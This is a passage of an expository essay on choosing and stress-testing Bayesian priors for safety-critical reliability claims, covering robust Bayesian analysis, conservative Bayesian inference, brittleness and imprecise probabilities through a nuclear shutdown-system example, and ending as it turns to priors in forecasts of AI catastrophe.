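RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, worried that companies could find parts of the draft too burdensome, including those on priors and sensitivity analysis. The work is a real burden for a small company, but most of it is writing down choices that the analysts have to make anyway.

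### Who chooses the alternatives

The main weakness of sensitivity analysis is that the analyst usually chooses both the original prior and the alternatives. Suppose an assessor starts from Beta(1, 50000) and, after 1,000 successes, reports 99.4% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor then tries Beta(1, 40000) and Beta(1, 60000), and gets 98.3% and 99.8%. The result looks stable, but a uniform prior would have given 10%. All three of the assessor's priors add at least 40,000 successes that nobody observed.

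This need not be deliberate. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British review of methods for evaluating health treatments, warns that subjective priors tend to have predictable biases. An analyst who is too sure of the original prior will probably also be too sure of which alternatives are reasonable.

The FDA recommends fixing the alternative priors before anyone sees the data. This prevents an analyst from dropping an awkward prior after seeing how it changes the result. Spiegelhalter and colleagues go further by deriving the sceptical prior from the trial's own design, which leaves the analyst less choice. They note that this works only if the trial's designers set a realistic target for the benefit, because an inflated target produces a "sceptical" prior that treats large benefits as plausible. A list of priors fixed in advance can still be too narrow, so a regulator needs to review it before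 testing starts.

The other remedy is to let critics supply alternative priors. In *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*, Spiegelhalter recommends recognising the many parties with a stake in an evaluation and using a "community" of priors. Experts can differ more than one analyst would anticipate. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reported nine clinicians' opinions about a new radiotherapy schedule, and two of the distributions did not overlap at all. For the shutdown system, the regulator and an independent engineer could each submit a prior before the test, and the operator could publish the test data so that others could try their own priors.

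Critics can choose bad priors too. Someone who gives zero probability to any failure rate below 1 in 1,000 will reject the system no matter how many times it succeeds, so critics, like the operator, should have to give evidence for their priors. Even a fair list contains only a few priors and may omit the least favourable one that fits the evidence, so robust Bayesian analysis searches a whole class of priors.

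## Robust Bayesian analysis: the worst answer a set of priors allows

Robust Bayesian analysis replaces a short list of alternative priors with a class of them, usually an infinite one, and calculates the lowest and highest posterior that any prior in the class gives. Berger set out the approach in *Robust Bayesian analysis* (1990) and later surveyed it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's summary that an answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give roughly the same answer.

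The simplest classes of priors use one family of curves and vary its parameters. Suppose the plant's shutdown system has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, and the claim is that its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. If an assessor allows every Beta(1, b) prior with b between 1,000 and 50,000, confidence in the claim ranges from 18% to 99.4%. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, warns that such a class may still be too narrow. Every prior in this one is a smooth curve that is highest at zero and falls steadily, so none puts a lump of probability at, say, 1 in 5,000.

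### Allowing for an error in the prior

A contamination class starts from one prior and lets part of it be wrong in any way at all. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, define it as all priors of the form

P = (1−e)P₀ + eQ

P₀ is the base prior the assessor would otherwise have used, e is the amount of error the assessor thinks possible in it, and Q is the contamination, which can be any distribution.

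To find the bounds, let M be the probability that the base prior gave to the test record, and let A be the part of M that comes from failure probabilities satisfying the claim. The Q that hurts the claim most adds nothing to A and as much as possible to the alternatives. It therefore puts all its probability on the one value outside the claim that best predicts the record. The Q that helps most does the same inside the claim. If L_out and L_in are the likelihoods at those two values, then

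lowest posterior = (1−e)A / [(1−e)M + e × L_out]

highest posterior = [(1−e)A + e × L_in] / [(1−e)M + e × L_in]

With a Beta(1, 10000) base prior and 1,000 successes, M is 0.909 and A is 0.606. The highest likelihood outside the claim is 0.905, at a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000, and the highest inside it is 1, at a failure rate of zero. If e is 0.1, the confidence lies between 60% and 70%, compared with 67% under the base prior alone. Before the test the range was 57% to 67%, so the 1,000 successes raised it by about three points without narrowing it.

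The 60% to 70% range looks fairly robust mostly because of the base prior, P₀. The next table keeps e at 0.1 and changes only P₀.

| Base prior | Confidence under the base prior alone | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 67% | 60% | 70% |
| Beta(1, 50000) | 99.4% | 90% | 99.5% |

Under the uniform prior, a clean record had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so a 10% contamination that predicts the record well almost completely determines the posterior. Under Beta(1, 50000), the same record had a 98% chance, so the contamination has little effect. Pericchi notes that classes built around a base prior become less precise when the data conflict with it. Optimistic priors therefore have the narrowest ranges after a clean record, and a reviewer who took a narrow range as a sign of a sound prior would favour optimistic priors, as happens with Box's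 test.

A contamination class is therefore useful when someone had good grounds for the base prior but might be somewhat wrong. It is less useful when the base prior was a guess, because the range is centred on that guess.

Berger and Berliner also study smaller classes, such as those limited to priors with a single peak. If Q has to peak at zero and fall steadily from there, as the base prior does here, the lowest confidence rises from 60% to 63%. This restriction is another assumption, though a mild one.

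### Starting from one statement

Conservative Bayesian inference, which gave the worst-case figures for replacement systems, uses no base prior, only the beliefs that the assessor can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor.

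The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the system on that basis. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain.

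Suppose an assessor wants to show that a system's chance of failing on its next use is no more than 1 in 1,000. The assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, but specifies nothing else about the prior. The remaining 1% could be the probability that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use would then be just over 1 in 100, about ten times the target. To justify 1 in 1,000 without any tests, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

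A few tests lower the worst case a great deal, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one. By their formula, four successes are enough to bring it below 1 in 1,000. That is a large improvement for four tests, and nearly all of it comes from the 99%.

### Why the worst prior has two points

The assessor might make a weaker statement about the shutdown system, such as being 90% sure that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, but the search for the worst one is short.

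Ask whether the expected failure probability after n successes can exceed some value c. It does exactly when the average of

(x − c)(1 − x)^n

over the prior is positive. The statement divides the prior into a good group, with 90% of the probability, and a bad group with 10%. The average over a group can never exceed the highest value in that group. So the worst prior can gather each group at the single point where the expression is highest, which leaves just two points.

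The worst-case prior puts the good group at the upper edge of its range, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. It puts the bad group at an intermediate value, because systems that fail very often would raise the average most but would hardly ever have passed the tests. This value is roughly 1/n above the final answer, where n is the number of tests. After 1,000 tests, the bad group's failure probability is about 1 in 880.

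If y is the bound in the statement, d is the doubt about it and z is the position of the bad group, the worst expected failure probability is

[(1−d) × y(1−y)^n + d × z(1−z)^n] / [(1−d)(1−y)^n + d(1−z)^n]

with z chosen to make this as large as possible. With no tests, z is 1 and the formula reduces to y + d − dy, which is about 0.1 in the example. After 1,000 successes it gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

An assessor who wanted a full prior might instead choose Beta(1, 23025), which also puts 90% of its probability below 1 in 10,000.

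| Failure-free tests | Worst case, failures per 100,000 uses | Beta(1, 23025), failures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,009 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 49 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

Both columns start from the same statement, so the difference between them comes entirely from the shape of the Beta curve. The gap is about 2,300-fold before testing, threefold after 1,000 tests and twelvefold after 100,000. The gap widens again because the worst case puts all the good systems at exactly 1 in 10,000, so no number of successes can bring the worst-case figure below that value.

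Bishop and colleagues think this floor is too conservative, because most experts who saw a very long run of successes would conclude that the system was better than their original bound. One remedy is to add a second statement of confidence. If the assessor is also 50% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, the worst case after 1,000 successes is 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the floor drops to 1 in 100,000. But people are very poor at judging such small probabilities.

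The other remedy is to give some probability to perfection. If half the prior probability is on perfection, the worst case after 1,000 successes is 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, and it falls towards zero as the successes continue. Bishop and colleagues think an expert can defend this belief more easily, because a very simple design and a formal proof of correctness are evidence that the developers got everything right. It is hard to imagine similar evidence that a system has faults but fails only once in ten million uses. Still, the result of a long test depends mostly on the belief in perfection, so that belief needs its own support.

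### Conservative for one question only

The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to know. Suppose the shutdown system has now passed 2,000 tests. For the expected failure probability, the worst prior puts the bad group's failure probability at about 1 in 1,600. If the assessor reuses that prior to calculate how sure we can be that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the result is complete certainty, because both the good and bad groups are below that threshold. The worst prior for this second question puts the bad group just above 1 in 1,000, which lowers the confidence to 98%.

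Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior for a question of this second kind also has two points, and they warn that naive attempts to be conservative can produce over-optimism. Their result also shows that passing more tests cannot always raise the worst-case confidence. If the assessor claims that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound used in the original statement, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however many tests the system passes, because the bad systems could have failure probabilities just above that bound and pass tests as easily as the good ones.

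Salako and Muhammad extend the method to any number of ranges, each with its own probability, and to records that include failures. They ask how likely the software is to handle the next m uses without failing. The worst prior still puts all of each range's probability at a single point, and most of these points are at the edge of a range.

A full prior can add a lot of confidence even when it looks pessimistic. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 successes support a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability. Under the worst prior that agrees with those probabilities, it takes between about 39,000 and 47,000 successes to support the same 99% chance, depending on where the ranges divide. In one of these cases, the worst prior places nearly all its probability on a failure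 probability of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that failure probability can pass thousands of tests, while most of the bad systems under the uniform prior would soon fail.

A single failure widens the absolute gap between the priors. The uniform prior then requires 9,229 uses in total, and the worst priors require between 52,000 and 63,000.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that this kind of conservatism is "relative, not absolute" because it depends on the claim, the data, the statistical model and the beliefs that the assessor can justify. If a report calls its prior "conservative", readers therefore need to know which claim it is conservative for. Salako and Muhammad also distinguish conservatism from robustness. In a robust analysis, the assessor compares the highest and lowest answers to see how much the prior matters, while in a conservative analysis, the assessor checks only whether the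 lowest answer is acceptable.

### The class is a choice too

In robust analysis, the assessor chooses a class of priors instead of a single prior, and that class can still be optimistic. Suppose someone copies a design target and declares 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million. The analysis finds the worst case among priors consistent with that statement, without testing whether the statement is justified. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the highest expected failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁵, about 25 times lower than a uniform prior would give. As the number of successes grows, it approaches one in a million, so the analysis reports the design target as if it were a test result.

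The best reply is that a single statement is much easier to check than a curve. A reviewer can ask for the record behind the 90%. If it comes from earlier systems, the calculation that required about 25 good systems from the plant's operator requires about 29 here. Few developers of critical software could supply that many, but evidence could at least settle the disagreement between the reviewer and the assessor. It is harder to settle with evidence whether b should be 10,000 or 50,000.

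### Nobody believes the worst prior

A prior with two points implies that every other failure probability is impossible, which no engineer believes. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints that define the collection of priors, which they call a credal set. They treat the worst prior only as the member of that set that gives the lowest answer, not as a description of what the assessor believes.

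This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it is less convincing if the whole result depends on a prior that the assessor would immediately reject. Pericchi distinguishes two uses of a class of priors. The class can be a collection of priors that are each sensible, or a model of ignorance in which only the class as a whole has to make sense. The two-point prior is acceptable only in the second use. Pericchi also says that classes defined by the probabilities of ranges, as in conservative Bayesian inference, are a natural way to elicit statements from experts but allow "very wild priors".

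A density-ratio class excludes priors with extreme spikes. In one version, the assessor starts from a base curve and allows any prior whose height, before rescaling to a total of 1, is between one and three times the height of that curve. The odds on a claim can then differ from those under the base prior by at most a factor of three in either direction, whatever the data. With Beta(1, 10000) as the base, the confidence after 1,000 successes ranges from 40% to 86%. However, the location of this range again depends on the base prior, and the assessor must justify the factor of three. Pericchi notes that such limits can be very difficult to assess.

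### When the range is too wide to use

Allowing every possible prior avoids the need to choose a class, but Pericchi reports that it usually leaves posterior probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. The range is narrower in a few cases, including one that Berger and Thomas Sellke used in 1987 to prove that p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, cannot serve as evidence for or against an exact hypothesis.

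Even modest beliefs can give an uninformative answer once a failure occurs. Suppose the shutdown system has failed once in a million uses, and the assessor has stated only the 90% belief. That belief allows a prior under which every good system is perfect. Under that prior, the failure proves that this system is bad. The assessor hasn't limited how bad a bad system can be, so the worst expected failure probability is 1, despite 999,999 successes.

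Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss such results as too conservative, because they show which unfavourable claims the assessor's evidence cannot rule out. To avoid such a result, an assessor needs at least three ranges and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Their logic is right, but in practice nobody would scrap a valve with that record, so an assessor who gets such an answer should look for more beliefs they can justify before reporting it.

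A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) describe a rule for safety certification in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. The system is safe, given what is known, if even the worst value in the range meets the requirement, and unsafe if even the best value misses it. Otherwise the information is not enough to decide, and a regulator may refuse approval for that reason. After 1,000 successes, the shutdown system's worst case of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000. It misses a requirement of 1 in 50,000, and no number of further successes will change that unless the assessor can justify a stronger statement.

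### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues are better known for a more troubling result, which they call brittleness. For some classes of priors, the range of posteriors is as wide as possible, no matter how much data the analyst collects.

Owhadi and colleagues study an analyst who does not know a whole distribution, such as the sizes of possible losses, rather than a single failure probability. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can specify a prior for all of the infinitely many features of the unknown distribution, so the analyst specifies the prior for a large but finite number of them, such as the average, the average square and the average cube, and leaves the rest open. Owhadi and colleagues prove that however many features the analyst fixes and however many measurements the analyst takes, if the measurements are precise enough,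 some priors in this class put the posterior estimate of the average near 0 and others put it near 1.

A shorter paper, *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), shows how this happens with a single measurement of 0.5. The first model is a family of smooth curves under which the estimated average is also 0.5. The second model adds a very narrow notch at 0.5 to almost all the curves, which makes that measurement a billion times less likely under them. Only a few curves, concentrated near 1, have no notch. The two models are almost indistinguishable before the measurement. Afterwards, only the curves without a notch could plausibly have produced the data, so the estimate jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1. If the curves near 0 were the ones without a notch, the estimate would move towards 0 instead.

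The single failure in a million uses had the same effect on a smaller scale. The perfect systems could not have produced it, just as the notched curves could hardly have produced a measurement of 0.5, so all the probability moved to the remaining possibilities.

The notched prior was designed around the data, but according to Owhadi and colleagues, the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data. This is also true of the two-point prior, whose bad group moves as the tests accumulate. Rejecting the result because its prior depends on the data would therefore mean rejecting robust Bayesian analysis altogether.

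They also tried to exclude such priors by requiring every distribution in the class to give the observed data a similar probability. In their example, the upper bound on the quantity of interest was 50% before the data. When every distribution had to give the data exactly the same probability, the bound stayed at 50%, but the analyst could not learn anything from the data. When the probabilities could range from half to twice a reference value, the bound rose to 80%, and with a factor of ten it rose to 99%, however many data points there were. They conclude that there is a trade-off between the ability to learn from data and robustness to the prior.

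*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) reports related results, and the statistician Christian Hennig raised a simpler objection in the comments on a blog post about them. He suggested that Bayesians could admit that bad priors exist close to their own and avoid them "because they look silly". Owhadi and Scovel agreed in part. If the model is correct and the possible parameter values have limits, a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of values is robust in the sense they were discussing. But if the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior may not be robust. Since analysts can rarely be sure that a model is correct, avoiding silly-looking priors gives only partial protection.

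The danger is smaller for pass-or-fail tests. Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, although that did not help the assessor with one failure and one stated belief. Estimates of how large a catastrophe might be are more exposed, because the data contain little information about the tail. Two distributions with the same average and standard deviation can differ by a factor of 14 million in the probability of a result at least six standard deviations from the average. Owhadi and colleagues call that comparison almost perversely extreme, since a moderate amount of data would usually reveal which distribution was correct. They add that a distribution could look like a bell curve in the middle and still have much fatter tails, and a reasonable amount of data might not show the difference.

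A suggested remedy is to use coarser models. Rounding the measurements coarsely enough restores robustness, but it weakens the guarantee that the estimate will approach the truth as data accumulate.

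## Imprecise probabilities: reporting a range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians go further than robust analysis and argue that thin evidence may not justify any single probability. In their view, a rational person should believe only what the whole set of priors supports and report the range of probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi was defending this view by 1974, the statistician Peter Walley worked out much of its mathematics in a 1991 book, and the philosopher James Joyce gave an influential defence in 2010.

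Proponents of imprecise probabilities argue that thin evidence is compatible with several probabilities, and that a belief should be no more precise than the evidence for it. The resulting set of probabilities is useful only if it also changes in response to data and helps people make decisions. Critics have challenged each of these steps.

### Two coins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. The other may be biased, and nobody has seen it tossed. Many Bayesians would give heads a probability of one half for both coins, although only the first coin's probability is supported by observed tosses.

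A defender of imprecise probabilities would keep the probability of one half for the first coin and use a credal set for the second. A credal set contains every probability distribution the assessor considers compatible with the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If a system's upper probability of failure is 0.3, its lower probability of working is 0.7. When new data arrive, the assessor updates each member separately by Bayes' rule.

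The arithmetic is the same as in robust Bayesian analysis, but the range can mean something different. In a robust analysis, the assessor may have one correct prior that nobody has identified, and more careful questioning could narrow the range. Levi and Walley distinguished that case from one in which no single prior is correct. In the second case, only more evidence about the system, not more questioning of the assessor, could justify a narrower range.

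A choice devised by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 shows how a range of probabilities differs from a single number. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single probability distribution makes both choices best. But if the probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, each choice has a better worst case than its alternative.

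This does not show that everyone must use a set of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) notes that evidence might permit several precise probabilities, any one of which a rational person could hold. A precise Bayesian can also distinguish the two coins, because one more toss would hardly change the probability for the familiar coin but could greatly change it for the unfamiliar one. This is a good reply about belief, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, a preference many people find reasonable.

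### Walley's model for counting failures

Walley wanted a set that expressed near-total ignorance but still allowed learning from data. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that he had proved that the only model satisfying two natural principles of ignorance gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Since this model is useless in practice, he proposed sets that come close to it.

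His imprecise Dirichlet model, published in 1996, is the best-known example. For tests that a system either passes or fails, it contains every Beta prior worth a fixed number of imaginary trials, s, whatever share of those trials are failures. After r failures in n real trials, the probability that the next trial fails runs from

r / (n + s) to (r + s) / (n + s)

The lower value is calculated by counting all the imaginary trials as successes, and the upper value by counting them all as failures. In Walley's example, which Lee works through in a software guide, one of six marbles drawn from a bag is red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from 0.125 to 0.375.

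After n successes and no failures, the probability of failure ranges from 0 to s/(n+s), where s is the caution parameter. If s is 1, the plant's shutdown system starts with a range from 0 to 1, and after 1,000 successes the upper value is 1 in 1,001. It takes s successes to reduce the upper value from 1 to 1/2.

Fixing s excludes the assessor's Beta(1, 10000) prior, which is worth 10,001 imaginary trials. The set still includes Beta(0.01, 0.99), the optimistic prior that a check on effective sample size would miss. But it also includes equally weak priors that give failure a high probability, so the optimistic one cannot determine the upper end of the range.

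The model's upper value for the chance of failure also doesn't depend on how finely failures are classified. Suppose one engineer records only passes and failures, while another divides failures into nine types. If each spreads a uniform prior over the possible outcomes, then after 1,000 successes the first puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,002 and the second puts it at about 1 in 112, even though the system is the same. Walley's upper value is 1 in 1,001 for both.

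The range may still be too wide to support a stronger claim. With s = 1 and after 1,000 successes, confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 ranges from 10% to 100%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it ranges from 63% to 100%. Engineers often display such results as a probability box, a pair of curves that give the lowest and highest confidence that the failure probability is below each limit.

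### Choosing with a range

Suppose the plant has to decide how to put the shutdown system into service. A failure would cost $10 million, and the failure probability lies between 0 and about 1 in 1,000. A full backup costs $5,000 per use and would prevent the loss. A partial backup costs $3,000 per use and would halve the expected loss. Another supplier offers the same full backup for $6,000.

| Option | Expected cost per use if failures never happen | Expected cost per use if 1 in 1,000 uses fails |
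|---|---|---|
| System alone | $0 | $10,000 |
| Partial backup | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Full backup | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Full backup, other supplier | $6,000 | $6,000 |

A worst-case rule, often called maximin, compares the highest expected cost of each option and chooses the $5,000 backup.

Levi's rule keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set, though he allowed further conditions to narrow the choice. The system alone is best if the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, and the $5,000 backup is best if it is higher. The set has members on both sides of that threshold, so the rule keeps both options. It excludes the partial backup because one of the other two is always cheaper.

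Maximality, a more lenient rule associated with Walley, rejects an option only if every member ranks it below the same alternative. It rejects the $6,000 backup because the $5,000 one is always cheaper. It keeps the partial backup because that option beats the $5,000 backup if the failure probability is below 4 in 10,000 and beats the system alone if the probability is above 6 in 10,000.

Maximality looks too lenient here. If the plant ran the $5,000 backup on half its uses, it would spend $500 less per use on average than with the partial backup, whatever the failure probability. Once that plan is on the list, maximality rejects the partial backup too. Levi's rule gives a more sensible shortlist but leaves the plant to choose from it on other grounds. Maximin selects one option, but in this case its choice depends only on the upper value in the set. Whether there are ethical reasons for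 such caution is a separate question.

### A set that never learns

The completely open set has a serious defect, which philosophers call belief inertia. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth are. If each marble is put back after it is drawn, every green draw multiplies the odds of "all green" by ten. Someone who starts at even odds is 99.9% sure after three green draws. But the open set also contains priors of a billion to one against, a billion billion to one against, and so on without limit, so even after four billion green draws, the probability of "all green" still ranges from 0 to 1.

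Removing the most extreme starting probabilities does not solve this. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proves that a set of priors can fail to narrow even if all its members start within a moderate range. Suppose an assessor allows every prior that puts the shutdown system's expected failure probability between 0.01% and 10%. One such prior is equivalent to having already seen a million trials, a tenth of them failures. After 1,000 real successes, its expected failure probability drops only from 10% to 9.99%. Stronger priors move even less, so the top of the range stays at 10% however long testing continues. The range can narrow in Walley's model because the model limits the strength of the priors.

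Joyce accepts inertia in some cases. He argues that people who know nothing about a coin's bias also don't know how its tosses should change their opinions. That is defensible for a single coin, but Vallinder argues that anyone who includes every probability function the evidence allows will have a completely open range for almost any claim that the evidence does not logically settle. Such a person could never learn anything from a safety test.

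Rinard's solution is to deny that the open range is ever right. Someone who knows that one urn holds only green marbles, and knows nothing about another, should be more confident of drawing green from the first. The range for the second urn therefore cannot reach 1. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes avoiding inertia by constraining the set as a whole. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not arise for a large class of sets.

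These replies show that people with imprecise beliefs can learn from evidence, but they give less support to the idea that evidence alone determines which probabilities belong in the set. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma, because ways of escaping inertia also seem to go beyond the evidence. Vallinder concludes that defenders may have to either accept a largely subjective starting set or add more structure to the theory.

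In Walley's model, the upper value can also stay at 1 when the test records are imperfect. Suppose the plant's checking program misses one failure in a million. A system that always fails would then have a 1 in 10^6000 chance of passing 1,000 tests through checking errors. Walley's set includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the system always fails, and under some of them this remains the most probable explanation even after 1,000 passes, so the upper value doesn't fall. If checking were perfect, a single success would rule it out. The assessor can avoid the problem by excluding priors with an expected failure probability above, say, 99%, but must then justify that limit.

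### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can also make a range wider, an effect statisticians call dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it mathematically in 1993, and the philosopher Roger White turned it into a puzzle in 2010. Someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly one half. You then see the coin land with the claim facing up, which means it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

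White finds this widening absurd because seeing an unfamiliar claim seems irrelevant to how a coin landed. Seeing the claim's denial would also have widened the range to 0 to 1. White argues that since you knew this beforehand, you should have had the wide range from the start.

An example from an industrial plant makes dilation look more reasonable. An inspector knows that a valve is open half the time. A panel light shows its position, but the inspector has no idea whether "on" means open or closed. When the light comes on, a colleague who trusts the usual wiring thinks the valve is probably open, while another who suspects reversed wiring thinks it is probably closed. Neither has made a mistake, and an inspector who cannot choose between them has good reason to be unsure.

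The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply to White's argument. The two possible observations lead to the same range of probabilities but different sets of probability functions. Functions that give a high probability to the wiring being correct also give a high probability to the valve being open if the light comes on, and a low one if it stays off. An assessor who reports only the range loses this information.

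Dilation still causes trouble for decisions. Suppose the inspector can make a bet that wins $15 if the valve is open and loses $10 if it is closed. Without looking at the light, the expected gain is $2.50. After looking, the worst expected result is a $10 loss, so an inspector who follows maximin will refuse the bet. That inspector would pay up to $2.50 to avoid seeing the light. A precise Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information, because its expected value is never negative. Dilation also means that a wide range does not always indicate a lack of data, so a report should explain where the width comes from.

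### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that no good rule tells people with imprecise probabilities how to act. Suppose the probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, and a bookmaker offers two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

Bet A's expected result ranges from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and bet B's from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. If people consider the bets one at a time, maximin requires them to refuse both, while Levi's rule and maximality permit them to. Elga thinks that nobody who knew both bets were coming could rationally turn down the certain $5 from taking both.

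One way out is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But people would then have to assign a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and they wanted a range to avoid that kind of precision. Another way out is to plan ahead and accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, bet B has the same consequences whether or not they were offered bet A earlier, so accepting it cannot be rationally required in one case and optional in the other.

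In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga has not established this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chandler and others identified a decision rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Other defenders of imprecise probabilities object that this rule gives odd advice in other cases, and think refusing both bets can be permissible. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that our intuitions about such sequences of choices support imprecise beliefs.

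Elga's argument is more of a problem for a theory of perfect rationality than for a regulator, who can compare whole plans in advance. Taking both bets beats refusing both under every member of the set, so all three rules forbid refusing both when they are applied to whole plans. The argument has more force when different officials make related decisions years apart. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and nobody may notice that the refusals together gave up a guaranteed benefit.

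### Who sets the edges

Someone has to choose the endpoints of the range, and Rinard points out that any exact endpoint looks arbitrary. If the evidence cannot justify a probability of 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a range that begins at exactly 10%.

Engineers have run into this problem in practice. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) examines a system with four redundant components. An analyst expects 0.5% of failure events to disable all four. Of the 36 recorded events, 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. With s = 2, a common choice, the expected share of events that disable all four falls to 0.03%. But even if the true share were 0.5%, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no such event in 36, so the record gives little reason for such a large drop.

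Troffaes and colleagues conclude that the model learns too fast when a type of failure has never occurred. They let s vary between 1 and 10 instead, which raises the upper value to 0.11%. They suggest choosing the upper limit for s by asking how many single-component failures the analyst would need to see before halving the upper probability of a multiple failure. An engineer can understand that question, though the answer is still a judgement.

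Like any class of priors, Walley's set can end up incorporating a design target. Suppose the plant's operator allows only priors with an expected failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. With s = 1, the upper expected failure probability after 1,000 successes is about 1 in a million, although a system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average could easily have passed all 1,000 trials. With s = 1,000, the upper value is 1 in 2,000.

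Without that restriction, the effect of s is easier to see. The table's last column gives the number of failure-free tests the plant needs before all three decision rules allow it to use the system alone.

| s | Upper failure probability after 1,000 successes | Successes needed to use the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,001 | About 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 501 | About 4,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 101 | About 20,000 |

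For a system with two outcomes, the Jeffreys prior corresponds to s = 1 and the uniform prior to s = 2 under the formulas in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). Those values therefore have some precedent, but they may not be right for a shutdown system.

The original problem therefore returns in a milder form. The amount of testing required is proportional to s, which the assessor chooses, and a reader can see the effect of that choice at once. With a single prior, by contrast, confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000 ranged from 10% to 99.9% after the same 1,000 successes, depending on the prior. Using a set of priors loses this advantage if the assessor also restricts the set to optimistic priors without evidence.

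Rinard suggests interpreting a range more modestly, as a claim only that values outside it are unjustified, not that every value inside it is equally acceptable. Several ranges can then be correct for the same evidence, some more specific than others, so nobody has to find a uniquely correct endpoint. Under this reading, an assessor who reports an upper value of 1 in 500 still has to justify ruling out anything higher.

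A track record gives limited help in choosing the endpoints. Forecasters who give single probabilities can be scored by a rule under which only an honest report earns the best expected score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A regulator who wants ranges from developers should therefore set s, and the evidence required for any further restriction, before testing begins.

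## Base rates and surveys in forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have even less data than reliability engineers. Engineers can test a plant's shutdown system 1,000 times, but nobody can run repeated trials of a technology that might kill everyone. The forecasts therefore depend even more on the choice of prior. Some forecasters take a base rate from a reference class, as Feynman did with earlier rockets. Others ask experts or people with good forecasting records, and some multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to catastrophe.

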